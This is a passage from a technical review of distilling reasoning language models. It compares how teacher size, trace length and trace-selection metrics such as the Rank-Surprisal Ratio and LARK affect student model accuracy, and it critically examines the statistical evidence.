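| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer scored higher after training on short traces than after training on long ones, and the reverse was true for all five larger students. The small students seem to have learned to write longer answers from the long traces without getting the benefit. One small student averaged 3,385 tokens per answer after training on long traces, compared with 576 after short ones. In one example, the version trained on long traces repeated itself and never stopped.

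The 32-billion-parameter student gained most from long traces, scoring 73.0% with them and 59.3% with short ones. Its short-trace teacher was the same model as the student, so the 14-point difference compares learning from a reasoning model with training on the student's own solutions, which is a weak baseline.

Teacher size mattered much less. Only the three smallest students averaged higher with the 3-billion-parameter teacher: Qwen2.5-0.5B by 3.5 points, Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.8 and Llama-3.2-1B by 1.9. These differences could easily be noise, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 only 40, and each counts for a fifth of the average. One AIME problem moves the average by two-thirds of a point, and five AMC problems account for 2.5 points of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 3.5-point difference. The effect was weaker still when Li and colleagues compared Gemma 2 teachers of 27 and 9 billion parameters,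 and Llama 3.1 teachers of 70 and 8 billion. No student averaged more than 1.9 points lower with the larger teacher, and one averaged 6.8 points higher.

The trace-length result is harder to attribute to chance because it also appears on the large test sets. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41.6% of the 5,000 MATH test problems after training on long traces and 52.3% after training on short ones. On GSM8K, it scored 63.8% with long traces and 71.7% with short ones. However, each student was trained only once, so the experiment doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

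Small students can learn from long traces in other conditions. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did well on MATH-500 after training on far more examples. It started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which seems to help. Li and colleagues found that long traces disadvantaged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B much less than the general model of the same size, and suggested that small students may lack the subject knowledge they need to learn from strong reasoners.

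Two passes through about 5,000 examples may also have been too little training to get past the early phase of long, unproductive answers that Ren and colleagues observed. But longer training may not help every small model, since their 1.7-billion-parameter student gained little.

### Mixing easy and hard traces

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called Mix Distillation, which trains a small student mostly on easier traces, with a minority of harder ones. Mix-Long combines one part long traces with four parts short ones. Mix-Large combines one part traces from the large teacher with four parts from the small teacher. The easier traces are meant to keep the training data close to what the student already writes, while the harder ones introduce better reasoning.

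Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% with Mix-Long, compared with 43.4% on short traces alone and 40.3% on long ones. With Mix-Large it averaged 45.8%, about 6 points more than with either teacher alone. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, but by only about 2 points over the better single source. After training on Mix-Long, the student's answers averaged 1,249 tokens and still contained some of the branching typical of long traces. The researchers found that a one-fifth share of harder traces worked best on the same five tests they used to report the results, so the scores probably overstate the method's benefit a little.

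A difference in training settings may explain much of the gain. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the code for Mix Distillation updated the student's weights once every 20 examples, while the code for ordinary distillation did so every two. The mixed students therefore received a tenth as many updates. When they updated every student once per 20 examples, a student trained only on the large teacher's traces matched or beat the one trained on the mixture. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, not on the 3-billion-parameter students that had shown the original gain, so mixing might still help smaller models. But the original comparison can't separate the effect of the mixture from that of less frequent updates.

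### The missing baseline

Training with fewer updates could look like an improvement because ordinary distillation was making the student worse. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated this comparison with a pre-distillation baseline, and most of the distilled students scored below it. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34.2% after training on short traces and 27.0% after training on long ones, but the short traces may just have harmed it less.

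It is still unclear why the students got worse. They may have forgotten some of their earlier training, or the teachers' solutions may have been worse than the examples the developers had used to fine-tune the students. Students that received fewer updates declined less, which fits the idea that training changed well-tuned models too much.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also objected to keeping only the problems that both teachers solved. They accepted that this filter is a sensible way to compare the quality of two sets of traces. But in practice, a developer would use every problem the chosen teacher solves, and the filter removes a stronger teacher's advantage of solving more problems and harder ones. Their last objection was that some students were larger than their teachers, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation.

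### A second test on BIG-Bench Hard

For their own experiment, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks where distillation was likely to help. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as alphabetizing words, completing sequences of brackets and tracking objects as people swap them. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. The students had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One comparison used Qwen2.5 teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the other used the original study's long-trace and short-trace teachers. Each student trained on all the examples its teacher had solved, up to 150 per task.

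Kajitsuka and colleagues counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the less capable teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. They applied this criterion only to tasks where distillation reliably beat the baseline. They conclude that the capacity gap "does not consistently dominate", but it appeared in 8 of 11 such tasks in the teacher-size comparison, compared with only 2 of 10 in the trace-length comparison.

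Averaging their per-task scores by student size makes the pattern easier to see. The scores before distillation cover all the examples in each task, and the others cover only the test questions.

| Student | Before distillation | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
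| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Distillation helped students of every size, so this experiment is a fairer test of teachers than the mathematics one. The smallest student scored more than 4 points higher with the smaller teacher, while the other three scored about 2 points higher with the larger teacher. Li and colleagues had similarly found that only the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. In both experiments, scores differed much less between teachers than between one student size and the next.

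Long traces did slightly better than short ones at every student size. This seems to contradict the original study, but the traces in this experiment were not very long. When Kajitsuka and colleagues limited answers to 4,000 tokens, students of the long-trace teacher averaged only 340 to 450 tokens, and those of the short-trace teacher averaged 235 to 300. The original study's small student averaged almost 3,400 tokens after training on long traces. The new result is therefore weak evidence about whether small students can handle traces thousands of tokens long.

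The individual task results are also noisy. Most tasks had 100 test questions, so two equally good students could easily score 7 points apart. The difference between teachers varied widely by task. On tracking three objects, the smallest student scored 95% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher and 69% with the 72-billion one. On an arithmetic task just outside the chosen 15, it scored 58% with the smaller teacher and 89% with the larger.

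Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that noise is more likely to hide a capacity gap than to create one. Yet if the two teachers were equally good, the smaller one would still lead by chance on about half the tasks, and with the smallest student it would lead on at least 8 of 11 tasks about 11% of the time. To check for noise, the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. On one of these tasks, the smallest student's scores had a standard deviation of 12.7 points. None of the four tasks had shown a capacity gap, so we can't tell from the repeats whether the eight gaps were real.

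### Better traces or more of them?

The strongest result in favour of the larger teacher came from a task of completing bracket sequences. Over three seeds, the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 49.7% with the 72-billion-parameter teacher and 13.0% with the 14-billion-parameter one. This difference was far larger than the variation between runs. The larger teacher had solved 90 of the training problems and the smaller one 49.

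To test whether the extra examples explained this, Kajitsuka and colleagues retrained the students using only the problems both teachers had solved. On the bracket task, the average difference between the two teachers' students fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. On word sorting, where the larger teacher had provided a third more examples, it fell from 5 points to 1.8. Across all 15 tasks and four student sizes, the larger teacher's students averaged 68.0% and the smaller teacher's 67.5% before the retraining, and 64.3% and 65.7% after it.

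These results partly reconcile the two studies. On the same problems, a stronger teacher's traces were no better for small students and may have been slightly worse. The stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from solving more problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend first checking that distillation improves on the student's original score, then choosing the stronger teacher if the teachers perform very differently. The advice is sensible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the two tasks where one teacher had solved many more problems than the other.

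A weaker teacher can sometimes make up its shortage of correct solutions if the experimenter samples it many times on each problem. This would narrow the gap on problems the teacher solves occasionally, but not on those it can never solve. Experiments that hold the number of examples fixed are therefore useful for showing what a teacher contributes besides quantity.

### A lower-scoring teacher can still teach better

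Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* for OpenThoughts, a project that builds public training data for reasoning models. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each of three teachers: DeepSeek-R1, the finished version of QwQ-32B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has 14 billion parameters. The table shows the students' average scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

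| Teacher | After training on programming traces | After training on mathematics traces |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B produced the better student even though R1 is stronger on several of the tests. R1 outscored it by 9 points on a set of programming contests, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance-exam questions. The standard errors of the students' averages were about half a point, so the differences of 1.9 and 2.6 points between those averages are probably not just noise in the tests. However, after training on mathematics traces, R1's student scored 4 points higher than QwQ-32B's on programming.

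Weaker teachers are not generally better. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the smallest of the three teachers, produced by far the worst students. The student trained on its programming traces scored only 0.5% on the programming tests, possibly because it failed to produce usable programs at all. QwQ-32B may also have had an advantage because it belongs to the same model family as the student.

Guha and colleagues then used QwQ-32B to generate 1.2 million examples and trained OpenThinker3-7B on them. This student averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1. The questions and the amount of data also differed, so the choice of teacher can explain only part of that improvement. Still, the result shows that a student can do very well without the strongest teacher.

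*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested a larger set of teacher-student pairings and found similar results. Models with 671 and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. A teacher could also be too weak. Traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking could be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student. Neither the teacher's size nor its test scores reliably predicted how much a student improved.

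Hu and colleagues compared nine teachers on three mathematics datasets, using students with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the students only on questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly, a stricter version of the filter that Kajitsuka and colleagues criticised. More accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. This is good evidence that a correct trace from a stronger model need not be a better example. But a developer can't use this result to choose between teachers when the stronger one can also supply more correct traces.

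### Being strong at the task itself

A teacher's general ability may matter less than how well it does the particular task. Chaganti (2026) tested this in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* with a very small student, Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote short summaries of news articles and labeled each article for attributes such as tone and urgency. Two of the teachers had 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In another comparison, a commercial service trained the student with OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. A panel of three AI models judged the summaries against a checklist, and its majority votes also served as the correct labels.

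| Teacher | Teacher's summaries | Student's summaries | Student's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B reasoning model | 88.6 | 75.1 | 55.3 |
| 8B ordinary model | 68.8 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| 120B model, commercial service | – | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| No teacher | – | 56.3 | 47.9 |

The reasoning model's summaries scored about 20 points higher than the ordinary model's, and its students' summaries scored 18 points higher than those of the ordinary model's students. Even a student with 0.6 billion parameters benefited from the better of two equal-sized teachers. The two 8-billion-parameter teachers were about equally accurate on labels, and so were their students. The largest teacher's student was best at labels but not at summaries. Teacher size may not be the reason, because the service also generated extra training data.

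Chaganti attributes the better summaries to the teacher being a reasoning model. But the students trained only on the teachers' final outputs, not their reasoning traces, and the two Llama models differ in more than their ability to reason. The results better support the idea that a student inherits its teacher's skill at a specific task. The test set had only 93 articles, and on the tone label, the reasoning teacher's students scored anywhere from 11.8% to 58.1% depending on the random seed.

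The reasoning teacher was the better writer, but its students were less faithful to the source on short articles. On the 22 shortest, 55% of their summaries contained only claims that the article supported, compared with 74% for the ordinary teacher's students. The reasoning teacher's students tended to invent details when they had little text to work from. The subgroup is too small to establish the size of the difference, but a single score for the teacher would not have shown it at all.

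### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted one for distillation, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students trained from scratch on web text and matched the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. They measured performance by the loss on ordinary text, which is the average surprisal per token, so lower is better. The law predicts the student's loss $L_S$ from the teacher's loss $L_T$:

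$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the student and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by training on the same amount of text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

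A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have the teacher's loss, $L_T$. Everything after the plus sign is the extra loss from imperfect imitation. This extra loss shrinks as the student gets more parameters or data (the last bracket) and grows as the teacher improves (the terms between the plus sign and that bracket), because a better teacher's predictions are harder to match. In the experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher became more capable.

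Improving the teacher therefore lowers the teacher's loss but raises the student's extra loss, the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.3 to 2.2, while the extra loss rises from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.30. The student's loss falls from 2.50 to 2.45, then rises back to 2.50, so the middle teacher is best for this student and the strongest is no better than the weakest. A student with more parameters or more data has a smaller extra loss, so it can benefit from a stronger teacher before its own loss starts to rise.

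The law also predicts that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained on a lot of text and a large teacher trained on less should produce equally good students if their losses are the same. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a difference in learning ability, with a difference in size as a special case. Earlier, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best teacher's size grew in proportion to the student's, at about two and a half times as large. Busbridge and colleagues say a proportional rule follows from their law when the teachers have used their training compute efficiently, which helps to explain the earlier finding.

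The reasoning experiments are broadly consistent with this prediction. On both mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard, the smallest students tended to do better with the smaller teacher, and most larger students did better with the larger one. But the experiments compared only two teacher sizes at a time, so they can't identify the best teacher for a given student or test the formula itself.

The law describes students that learn from the teacher's full probabilities on web text, not from a few thousand selected traces. It also leaves out on-policy training, where strong teachers can fail too. It represents the teacher only by its loss, with no term for the length or style of its traces or the problems they cover. Two teachers with the same loss could write very different solutions to the same problem, which is why researchers have started measuring how well individual traces fit a particular student.

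## Why are some correct reasoning traces hard for a student to learn from?

Two correct traces for the same problem can have very different effects on a student trained on them. The main hypothesis is that a student learns most from a trace that contains something new but no step beyond the student's reach. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* compares this to the zone of proximal development, the psychological term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. A developer can estimate both novelty and reach before training, from the probabilities the student assigns to the trace's tokens. If the estimate is good, the developer doesn't have to train a student on every candidate set of traces.

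### Likelihood under the student

The simplest measure of how unfamiliar a trace is to the student is the average surprisal of its tokens under the student model, given the problem and all earlier tokens. A low average means that the student might well have written similar text itself. In 2025, Zhang, Dai and Peng proposed GRAPE, a method that trains the student on the responses with the lowest average surprisal.

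In a long trace, the student can also predict later tokens more easily because it has seen so much of the teacher's earlier text. Local Naturalness, which Just, Ko and Jia proposed in the same year, limits this effect by averaging the student's surprisal at each token when it sees only the few sentences before that token.

Both measures give better scores to text that is familiar to the student, but the student may learn little from such text. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio, proposed in January 2026, is an attempt to fix this. To test it, the researchers had eleven teachers write traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's traces separately. The table shows results for six of the teachers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks, and lower values of all three measures are meant to indicate better traces.

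| Teacher | Student's accuracy | Average surprisal | Local surprisal | Rank-Surprisal Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 0.65 | 1.16 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 50.0 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron-Super | 48.3 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8 | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.00 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 3.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.7 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 3.83 |

Magistral-Small's traces were the most familiar on both surprisal measures, but they produced the second-worst student. The least familiar traces, from gpt-oss-20b, produced the worst student, and the best teacher's traces were between these two in familiarity.

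### The Rank-Surprisal Ratio

The ratio adds a second property of each token, its rank. The token that the student considers most probable has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on through the vocabulary. A token can have a low probability and still rank near the top if the student is undecided between several continuations. For a trace with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$,

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}(t_k)}$$

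A lower ratio is better. The numerator is small when the tokens are among the student's preferred options, and the denominator is large when the student would not have chosen them confidently. The cap of 100 keeps a few very strange tokens from dominating the sum.

Consider two invented traces of five tokens each.

| Token | Trace A: probability | Rank | Surprisal | Trace B: probability | Rank | Surprisal |
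|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Total | | 5 | 0.90 | | 9 | 4.93 |

Trace A has an average surprisal of 0.18 and trace B has 0.99, so GRAPE would choose A. The ratio is 5/0.90 = 5.6 for A and 9/4.93 = 1.8 for B, which favours B. The student is often unsure on B, but the right token is always among its top three. If B's last token instead had a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 60, B's ratio would rise to 67/10.93 = 6.1, slightly worse than A's.

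Real traces show both kinds of failure. One trace from gpt-oss-20b contains the clipped phrase "Check no extra trick", and the student, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked "trick" 1,414th among possible next tokens. Nemotron-Super wrote "But the problem doesn't mention the height of", and every token after the first word was the one the student ranked most likely.

The ratio predicted how well students would do with each of the eleven teachers much more accurately than surprisal did. The researchers measured this with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the five students, the correlation was 0.86 for the ratio, 0.49 for average surprisal and 0.51 for local surprisal. It was only 0.23 for the teacher's test score and 0.01 for its number of parameters.

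The correlation of 0.86 is probably a little high, because it depends on the cap. With a cap of 50, or no cap, it fell to 0.70. The ratio may also depend less on the individual student than its definition suggests. When the researchers used Qwen3-14B to compute it for all five students, the correlation was still 0.79, so much of what the ratio measures must be common to all of them. The ranking of teachers was in fact largely the same across students, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus was the worst teacher for every one.

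The researchers then used the ratio to choose teachers, computing it on only 200 traces from each of six candidates. They excluded teachers that worked well for almost every student, because including them would have made the choice too easy. For each student, they picked the two teachers with the lowest ratios and averaged the resulting scores. The average was 48.3% with this method, compared with 48.7% for the best possible choices and 45.7% for the two largest teachers.

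But a developer usually needs only one teacher. When only the top-ranked teacher is counted, the averages were 48.8% for the ratio, 49.4% for the best possible choice and 47.7% for the largest teacher, so the ratio's lead over the largest teacher shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.1. The teacher ranked first by the ratio was Qwen3-30B-Thinking for all five students, and it also had the highest mathematics score of the six candidates. Choosing by that score would have given the same result, so this experiment doesn't show that the ratio can match teachers to particular students.

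### Can the student finish the trace?

Token probabilities are indirect evidence of whether a student can follow a trace. Li and colleagues tested this more directly in *Beyond Imitation* (September 2026) by giving a student the first part of a correct trace and measuring how often it could finish the solution. They call this measure prefix recovery.

The researchers used 1,000 correct traces. Half were "fragile", meaning the smallest student had a low estimated chance of success on them, and half were "robust", with similar lengths in both groups. They revealed 25%, 50% or 75% of each trace and sampled four continuations at each percentage, so each student made 12 attempts per trace. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the correct answer.

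| Student | All traces | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

The smallest student failed on more than half of its attempts at fragile traces, even though it started from correct reasoning. It did 66 points worse on fragile traces than on robust ones when shown a quarter of the trace, 49 points worse when shown half, and 23 points worse when shown three-quarters. Many fragile traces must therefore contain a difficult step well after the opening.

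The improvement with size is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report no results without a prefix, so the larger students may have solved more of the problems unaided. The choice of traces also exaggerates the difference. The fragile traces were chosen because the smallest student had trouble with them, so even another model of equal ability would probably have found some of them easier.

Prefix recovery may help explain why smaller students in the same study gained more from reverse KL divergence in both mathematics and programming. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, reverse KL beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points when the training traces were fragile and by 8.8 points when they were stable. Fewer traces are fragile for larger students, so they have less to gain from the teacher's full probabilities. These results are evidence about when to use a different loss, but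 they don't show whether a student learns more from traces it can almost finish than from those it finishes easily.

If the difficulty lies in particular steps, averaging over the whole trace may hide it. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (November 2026), Zhu, Wang and Shen proposed a measure that applies only at the point where the student goes wrong. The student first attempts each problem several times. The teacher then receives one of the wrong attempts, keeps the correct beginning and writes several continuations. The instructions given to the teacher depend on whether the student repeats one wrong answer or gives a different one each time.

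Zhu and colleagues take the continuations that reach the right answer and choose the one whose first eight sentences have the highest average log-probability under the student. They argue that once the student is past its mistake, the rest of any continuation is easy for it to predict. Favouring likely text is less risky here than in GRAPE, because every candidate corrects a mistake the student made.

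### An equally accurate but more concise teacher

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* found that small students learned more from shorter traces, but a concise teacher may also leave out steps that the student needs. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (July 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-8B as separate teachers for Qwen3-4B. They had trained both versions with RL, but one also received a penalty for long answers. Before training, the student averaged 46.33% across ten mathematics benchmarks.

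| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's average length (tokens) | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 58.98 | 5,036 | 58.96 |
| Concise version | 58.92 | 4,356 | 56.88 |
| No teacher, RL only | – | – | 57.40 |

The teachers were almost equally accurate, but the concise teacher's student scored 2.1 points lower than the other teacher's student, and slightly lower than the student with no teacher.

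In this experiment, the student trained on its own solutions rather than the teacher's traces, and RL made the correct ones more likely. The teacher only adjusted how much each token in a correct solution counted, giving more weight to tokens to which it assigned a higher probability than the student did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the concise teacher favoured tokens that cut the reasoning short, which suppressed intermediate steps the smaller student model needed.

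The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't check which steps the student had dropped. The student of the concise teacher did worse on nine of the ten benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual test. Still, they report only one student per teacher, and a two-point gap could change if they repeated the training. The experiment gives a reason not to choose teachers by accuracy and brevity alone, but it is weaker evidence about how much concise traces would harm a student trained on them directly.

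### Choosing among finished traces

The easiest remedy is to collect traces from several teachers and train only on those that suit the student. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio paper tested this on its 5,000 problems, each with 33 traces. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five students.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random trace per problem | 44.0 |
| Trace with the lowest average surprisal | 45.1 |
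| Trace that an AI judge rated highest | 48.5 |
| Trace with the lowest Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 51.3 |
| QwQ-32B's traces only | 50.1 |
| One trace from every teacher (55,000 in total) | 52.5 |

Choosing traces by the ratio beat random choice by more than 6 points for every student, a gain large enough to trust given that the training was repeated with three random seeds. But most of the gain comes from finding a good teacher. Depending on the student, 45% to 77% of the selected traces came from QwQ-32B, and using only QwQ-32B's traces was just 1.2 points worse. That 1.2-point difference is a better estimate of what choosing trace by trace adds, but it is too small to rely on.

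Training on a small selected set of traces also doesn't work better than using the full set for every student. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.5% with the selected traces and 41.5% with all 55,000, probably because its earlier training included less mathematical reasoning. The two Qwen3 students did better with the selected set.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, approached selection by asking which traces would reduce the student's training loss fastest. An exact answer would require a separate gradient calculation for every trace, so they approximate it from the student's token probabilities. Up to a constant factor, their score for trace $k$ simplifies to

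$$\text{score}_k = 2b_k - c\,\ell_k$$

where $\ell_k$ is the trace's average surprisal and $b_k$ is the average squared error of the student's predictions. For each token, the squared error is $(1-p)^2$, with $p$ the probability of the correct token, plus the squares of all the other tokens' probabilities. The constant $c$ is the total squared error divided by the total surprisal over all the candidates for a problem. Higher scores are better.

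The score favours near misses because squared error can't exceed 2, while surprisal has no upper limit. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and one other token 0.9. The squared error is 1.62 and the surprisal is 2.3. If those probabilities change to 0.001 and 0.999, the squared error rises only to 2.0, but the surprisal triples to 6.9. A token that the student already predicts confidently adds almost nothing to either term. The score therefore favours unfamiliar but reachable text, much as the Rank-Surprisal Ratio does.

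Yu and colleagues compared the methods on a similar pool of 5,000 problems, each with 33 traces. They counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was correct. The table shows the average over four benchmarks after training on one trace per problem.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.7 | 23.4 | 10.8 |
| Random | 48.4 | 32.8 | 21.0 |
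| GRAPE | 46.4 | 31.6 | 13.2 |
| Local Naturalness | 49.5 | 33.5 | 22.8 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 50.9 | 32.4 | 22.5 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 41.1 | 26.3 |

GRAPE did worse than random choice for all three students, including when they trained on three traces per problem, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. LARK did best every time, while the Rank-Surprisal Ratio did little better than random choice, despite its large advantage in the original study.

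LARK's lead may be smaller than it looks. One of the four benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. None of the students scored that high, and a student could improve on this test just by varying its answers. Without GPQA Diamond, LARK's lead over the next-best method for Qwen2.5-1.5B falls from 7.6 points to 3.0.

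The rankings of teachers also differ between the two studies. Yu and colleagues found that traces from gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4-reasoning-plus had high LARK scores and produced some of the best Qwen2.5-7B students on AMC problems. In the earlier study, these were the three worst of eleven teachers for the same student. The students in the LARK study were also much weaker. With traces chosen by the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% of MATH-500 problems within five attempts, compared with 87% on an average attempt in the earlier study. Shorter training or a tighter limit on answer length could explain the weaker results, and might favour teachers that write briefly. It is unclear which method selects better traces until someone tests both under the earlier study's conditions.

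### Letting the student choose during generation

Choosing among finished traces can't help if none of them suits the student. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the student influence the trace while the teacher is writing it. The teacher, QwQ-32B, writes up to 16 versions of about the first 4,000 tokens. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scores each by perplexity, which rises with average surprisal. The teacher continues from the versions with the lowest perplexity, and the process repeats with fewer candidates. At the end, the researchers keep one trace per problem and discard it if the answer is wrong.

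Students trained this way averaged 34.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.0% for standard distillation. A fairer comparison changes only the selection rule. Choosing at random gave 31.3% and choosing the highest perplexity gave 27.9%, so the rule itself added about 3.6 points over random choice. On GSM8K, which has more than a thousand questions, the difference was 7 points. That is too large to be noise in the test, but it could still reflect variation between training runs.

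The selected traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the student typically chose only once or twice per problem. Choosing among complete traces by the same teacher might therefore give much of the benefit.

GRAPE also prefers text that is likely under the student, and its poor results seem to come from the candidates it had to choose from. It chose among traces from eleven teachers, and the most familiar traces can come from a teacher with little to add. He and colleagues chose among samples from one strong teacher, all of which were likely to contain something new. When they trained the student on its own correct solutions, the training data had the lowest perplexity, but the student reached only 24.3%. Selecting by likelihood favours traces that teach nothing new when such traces are available, so it is more useful for choosing between solutions from a teacher already known to be effective.

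### Changing the order of training

Curriculum distillation keeps the same traces but changes the order in which the student sees them, usually from easier to harder, while Mix Distillation changes the proportions of easy and hard traces. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a curriculum based on prefix recovery. The student would start with traces it can finish from a moderately long prefix, then get shorter and shorter prefixes, and the traces it can't finish would come later.

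He and colleagues' method has two stages. In the first, before any selection, the student trains on 3,000 of the teacher's traces to learn the format of long reasoning. Without this stage, the final average was 29.1%, almost 6 points lower than with it and no better than standard distillation. The first stage therefore matters, but the comparison doesn't show that the order of training matters, because the first stage also gave the student a third more training examples and probably made its perplexity scores more reliable.

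### Adapting the teacher

A developer can also train the teacher to write reasoning that the student can follow. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained the teacher to match the student's token probabilities. A little of this training made the teacher's reasoning easier to learn from, but more of it damaged the ability that the student was supposed to learn. On a task about calendar dates, a Qwen2.5-3B teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8% within 80 training steps. The accuracy of its 0.5-billion-parameter student rose from 30.2% to 38.5%, then fell to 29.0%.

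TeacherGRPO uses RL to avoid this collapse. It rewards the teacher for correct answers and for staying close to the student's predictions, beginning with the tokens where the two differ most. It also penalises length, but less at steps where either model is uncertain, since those steps are more likely to be important. The student then learns from the trained teacher through ordinary distillation.

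Lei and colleagues tested the method on four sets of short questions about dates, science and common sense. When the students learned from the teacher's text, adapting the teacher raised the Qwen student's average score from 37.4% to 41.1% and a 270-million-parameter Gemma student's from 23.0% to 25.6%. When they learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, the gains were 6.3 points for Qwen and 3.0 for Gemma. The paper's text gives an average gain of 7.4 points for Qwen, but the gains for the three distillation methods in its results table average 4.9.

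The gains appeared with both model families and all three distillation methods, so the approach seems to work on these tasks. Better fit may not be the only reason, because the reward for correct answers also raised the Qwen teacher's own accuracy, from 67.9% to 69.4% on average and by almost 5 points on StrategyQA. The students may have benefited partly from this more accurate teacher. These tasks also need only a few steps of reasoning, so it is still unclear whether a teacher can adapt traces thousands of tokens long without losing what makes them useful.

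## Does the student learn the logic of a trace or its form?

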